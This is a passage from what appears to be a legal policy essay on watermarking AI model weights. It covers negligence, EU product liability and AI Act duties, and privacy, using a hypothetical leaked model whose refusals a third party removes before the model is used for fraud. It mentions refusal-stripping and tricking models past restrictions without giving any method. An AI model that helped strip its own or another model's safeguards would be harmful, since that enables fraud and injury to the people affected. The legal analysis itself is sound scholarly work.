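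American courts are wary of imposing a duty to prevent other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have not required car dealers to check whether their customers have driving licences, although some buyers will obviously drive badly. The article also gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the model misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. By the same reasoning, proving that a harmful model descends from Alder's is not enough to make Alder liable.

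Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their duty extends. The article argues that negligence suits the problem better than strict liability because a court can weigh a model's benefits to the public against its dangers. A rule that made developers pay for every misuse would apply even if a model only taught someone to program and that person later used the skill to steal.

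If Alder does owe a duty, the next issue is whether it was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a formula that some scholars use and others dispute:

*P* × *L* > *B*

In the formula's usual form, *P* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss, and *B* is the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it. Suppose a leak would cause $50 million of harm, and better access controls would cut the annual chance of a leak from 3 to 1 per cent. The controls would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, so if they cost $400,000, Alder was careless not to have them.

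A recipient mark is harder to assess in this way. It might deter a customer's employee from leaking the file, but nobody has measured by how much. Courts also look at what other companies do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes emerging standards for testing models, analysing risks and hiring outside auditors, and a developer that follows them has a defence. Weight watermarks do not appear to be an established custom, since the documentation Casper and colleagues checked for ten model families does not mention them. A victim would therefore struggle to show that leaving one out was negligent.

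Alder would then argue that the fraud was someone else's decision. A deliberate act by another person can break the chain of causation, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will say this about users who trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American Law Institute's summary of the opposing rule, that a later act does not relieve the first wrongdoer if it falls within the risk that made the first act wrongful. If Alder was careless because its poor security let criminals obtain a dangerous model, criminal use is the risk it should have guarded against.

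That rule helps the bank's customers, but they still have to link Alder to their losses through a series of acts by different people. Someone leaked the model, someone else uploaded it, a third person removed its refusals and a fourth sent the messages. Alder can also argue that its model made no difference. Convincing scam messages are easy to write, and the sender could have downloaded one of many open models instead. That argument would be much weaker if the harm required an ability that no public model had at the time of the leak.

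The type of loss is another obstacle. Courts often reject negligence claims for lost money when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Ramakrishnan notes that this rule could complicate a claim over money stolen from a bank account. The article proposes relaxing the rule when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A person who wrote such messages for a fraudster would be an accomplice, so the customers could try to rely on that proposal, but Alder would reply that its own version refused to write them.

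### The EU's new rules on defective products

European victims will soon have another way to seek compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that date.

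The bank's customers could not use the Directive, because it covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Suppose instead that Elm's chatbot, which runs on Alder's leaked weights, tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes damage the customer's lungs.

The customer must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the customer shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

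None of the presumptions concerns who made the product. If Elm has gone bankrupt and the customer wants to sue the company behind its model, the customer must identify that company, and a watermark could help. A court might order Alder to run its detector on Elm's file. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) says that evidence can include documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. It is debatable whether that covers a new laboratory test.

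A match could also affect the deadline for suing. The customer has three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the identity of the liable company. If an examiner traces the model five years after the injury, the customer may therefore still have time to sue, although the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

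Alder would have a good defence to the claim. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and the preamble extends this defence to a product that someone else caused to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. That would seem to cover weights stolen from Alder's own servers before any release. But Alder had already supplied the model commercially to three firms, and Cedar's recipient mark suggests that the file leaked after that delivery. The mark could therefore weaken Alder's defence against the injured customer, even though it helps Alder sue Cedar. No court has yet applied these rules to leaked weights.

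The developer of an open model may be exempt, because the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds such software into a car, the carmaker, not the software's developer, is liable for defects in the software. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* contrasts this with a commercial AI model, whose developer could be liable alongside the carmaker. Many open-weight models fall between these examples. A company may give its weights away to attract customers to a paid service. Its licence may also forbid certain uses, whereas the preamble describes free software as something anyone may run, copy, change and share.

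Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's refusals increases the risk. But every competent developer now foresees that people will do this, and a developer that includes it in its risk assessment may find it harder to argue that the modification was substantial.

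A company that modifies a model can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so an expert would have to compare the behaviour of the modified model and the original. If Alder's original gives the same advice about cleaning products, the fault probably came from Alder. With a proven lineage, the expert knows which original to test.

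Two further points limit what the Directive can do about misuse. A manufacturer is fully liable for a defective product even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw, but the product must be defective to begin with. The preamble counts foreseeable misuse only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by a child or a distracted machine operator. A criminal who deliberately retrains a model is very different. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) adds that causation may be hard to prove when software only prompted a person to make a harmful decision, and Elm would certainly raise this defence because a person mixed the chemicals.

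### Duties on people who modify large models

The EU's AI Act deals with regulators and fines more than with compensation. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on these duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

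A regulator applying that test has to know which model was the original and how much computing it took to train. A watermark or a comparison of weights could identify the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the amount of computing, the guidelines substitute a fixed number, a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for ordinary general-purpose models.

The test does little about the people most likely to cause harm. Removing a model's refusals can cost tens of dollars, while training the original may cost many millions, so the person who prepared Alder's model for fraud would fall far below the threshold. The Commission's measure is easy to calculate and spares small businesses paperwork, but it has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a modification is.

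The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models. If a leaked file carried a mark that Alder used only for its internal copies, a regulator would have good reason to inspect Alder's security. A finding that the security was inadequate might help victims in court, though the law firm Freshfields cautions that only breaches of some kinds of duty under the Act bear on whether a product is defective.

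### A reason not to mark

A developer that marks its weights may be creating evidence for people who want to sue it. Ramakrishnan describes a general incentive for companies that might have to pay for harm to avoid investigating their products' dangers, because the results can prove both that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive.

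The article applies this to the choice between open and closed release. If someone uses an open model for a cyberattack, the victims will often be unable to prove which model it was. If the attacker had used the developer's own service, its logs might have identified the model. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose open release, the riskier option. A weight watermark would weaken that incentive, at least when the police recover the attacker's copy. A developer worried only about lawsuits would therefore leave the watermark out.

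Detection creates a second risk because it gives the developer a record it would not have if it never looked. Suppose Alder regularly scans sharing sites and finds 500 descendants of its model with their refusals removed. Alder can no longer claim that it did not foresee misuse, and a jury may want to know what it did about them.

A developer who leaves the watermark out of an open model to avoid blame gains little anonymity, because an expert can compare a seized file with any published model, marked or not. Developers also have more reason to use some marks than others, since a lineage mark points to the developer, while a recipient mark points to a customer and gives the developer someone else to blame. Developers should therefore be more willing to mark private copies than public releases. Mistral's marked early-access model fits that pattern, but it is only one example.

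Governments could require developers to watermark their weights. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine, but it has no equivalent rule for weights. With such a rule, careful developers would no longer be the only ones exposing themselves to liability. A missing watermark could also help claimants under the EU's product liability rules, which presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A watermarking requirement may not qualify, because watermarks help trace harm rather than prevent it. However, the EU also applies the presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation, and like watermarks, these serve mainly as evidence.

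The practical objections to requiring watermarks by law are stronger. The law could not get marks into models that people have already downloaded, and developers in other countries might ignore it. If everyone had to use the same method, attackers would have only one to study. No accepted test exists for whether a watermark is good enough, so a company could comply by using one that disappears after an afternoon of fine-tuning. A duty limited to private copies of the most capable models would be easier to justify, because those copies have few recipients and a leak could do great harm.

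Another approach is to protect developers that cooperate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding companies that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. The protection would not cover statutory duties or harm from a company's own use of its models. As a further condition of such a scheme, a legislature could require companies to mark their weights and keep records.

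A complete safe harbour would have the perverse result of giving victims better evidence of where a model came from while barring them from using it against the developer. The framework's milder alternative is a rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour, which would let victims win if they could prove carelessness. A narrower rule might be enough. It could let a watermark prove lineage but stop lawyers from using the developer's routine scans as proof that it knew of a danger. US federal courts similarly do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant repaired a hazard after an accident, because that would discourage repairs.

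Third parties can also collect evidence that developers would rather not collect. In 2026 Cisco opened a public catalogue of open models that lists their origins, licences and security problems. Techzine's *Cisco Provenance Explorer checks LLMs’ origins* put it at nearly 900 models, which is less than 0.05 per cent of those on Hugging Face, though it could still include most of the popular ones. The catalogue is a company's description of public files and doesn't hold developers' keys or dated commitments, so it would be more useful to an investigator looking for likely parent models than to a court judging a watermark.

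Some companies would rather prevent leaks than trace them. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells secure computing, released a standard that keeps weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips, and that the system can't distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted. Alder could use both methods, with the recipient mark as a fallback if the encryption fails. Neither method helps restrict weights that a developer releases to everyone.

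### Marks that name people

Recipient marks may discourage people with good reasons to want a model. A researcher might hesitate to test a model for dangerous behaviour if the file could later link them to a crime. A journalist or dissident might not want any company to know they had downloaded it.

Colour printers offer a precedent for hidden identifying marks. Many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and the time of printing, which exposes every user to tracking. Privacy groups objected when they learned that manufacturers had not told customers. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked US intelligence report on which the dots were visible, but the FBI had already found the leaker, Reality Winner, through ordinary records of who had printed the report and who had emailed the site from work.

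For open models, a personal mark would also be unfair to the people it identified. Open-model licences generally allow anyone to share the files, so one person may download a model, compress it to run on cheaper computers and post a version that 100,000 others use. Every copy could carry the first person's mark. If one of those users committed a crime with the model, the evidence would point to the person who shared it, even though that person had no part in the crime.

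These objections are much weaker for a private licence between companies. Cedar knows that it is receiving a confidential file, can negotiate the terms and can refuse. Its employees are more exposed, particularly if Alder or Cedar gives each of them a separate copy. In that case, each mark could contain a random code, and an outside custodian could hold the matching names and reveal one only under a court order. Alder should also tell the employees that the mark exists. A warning might prompt a determined thief to try to remove the mark, but without one, a hidden mark probably can't deter anyone else.
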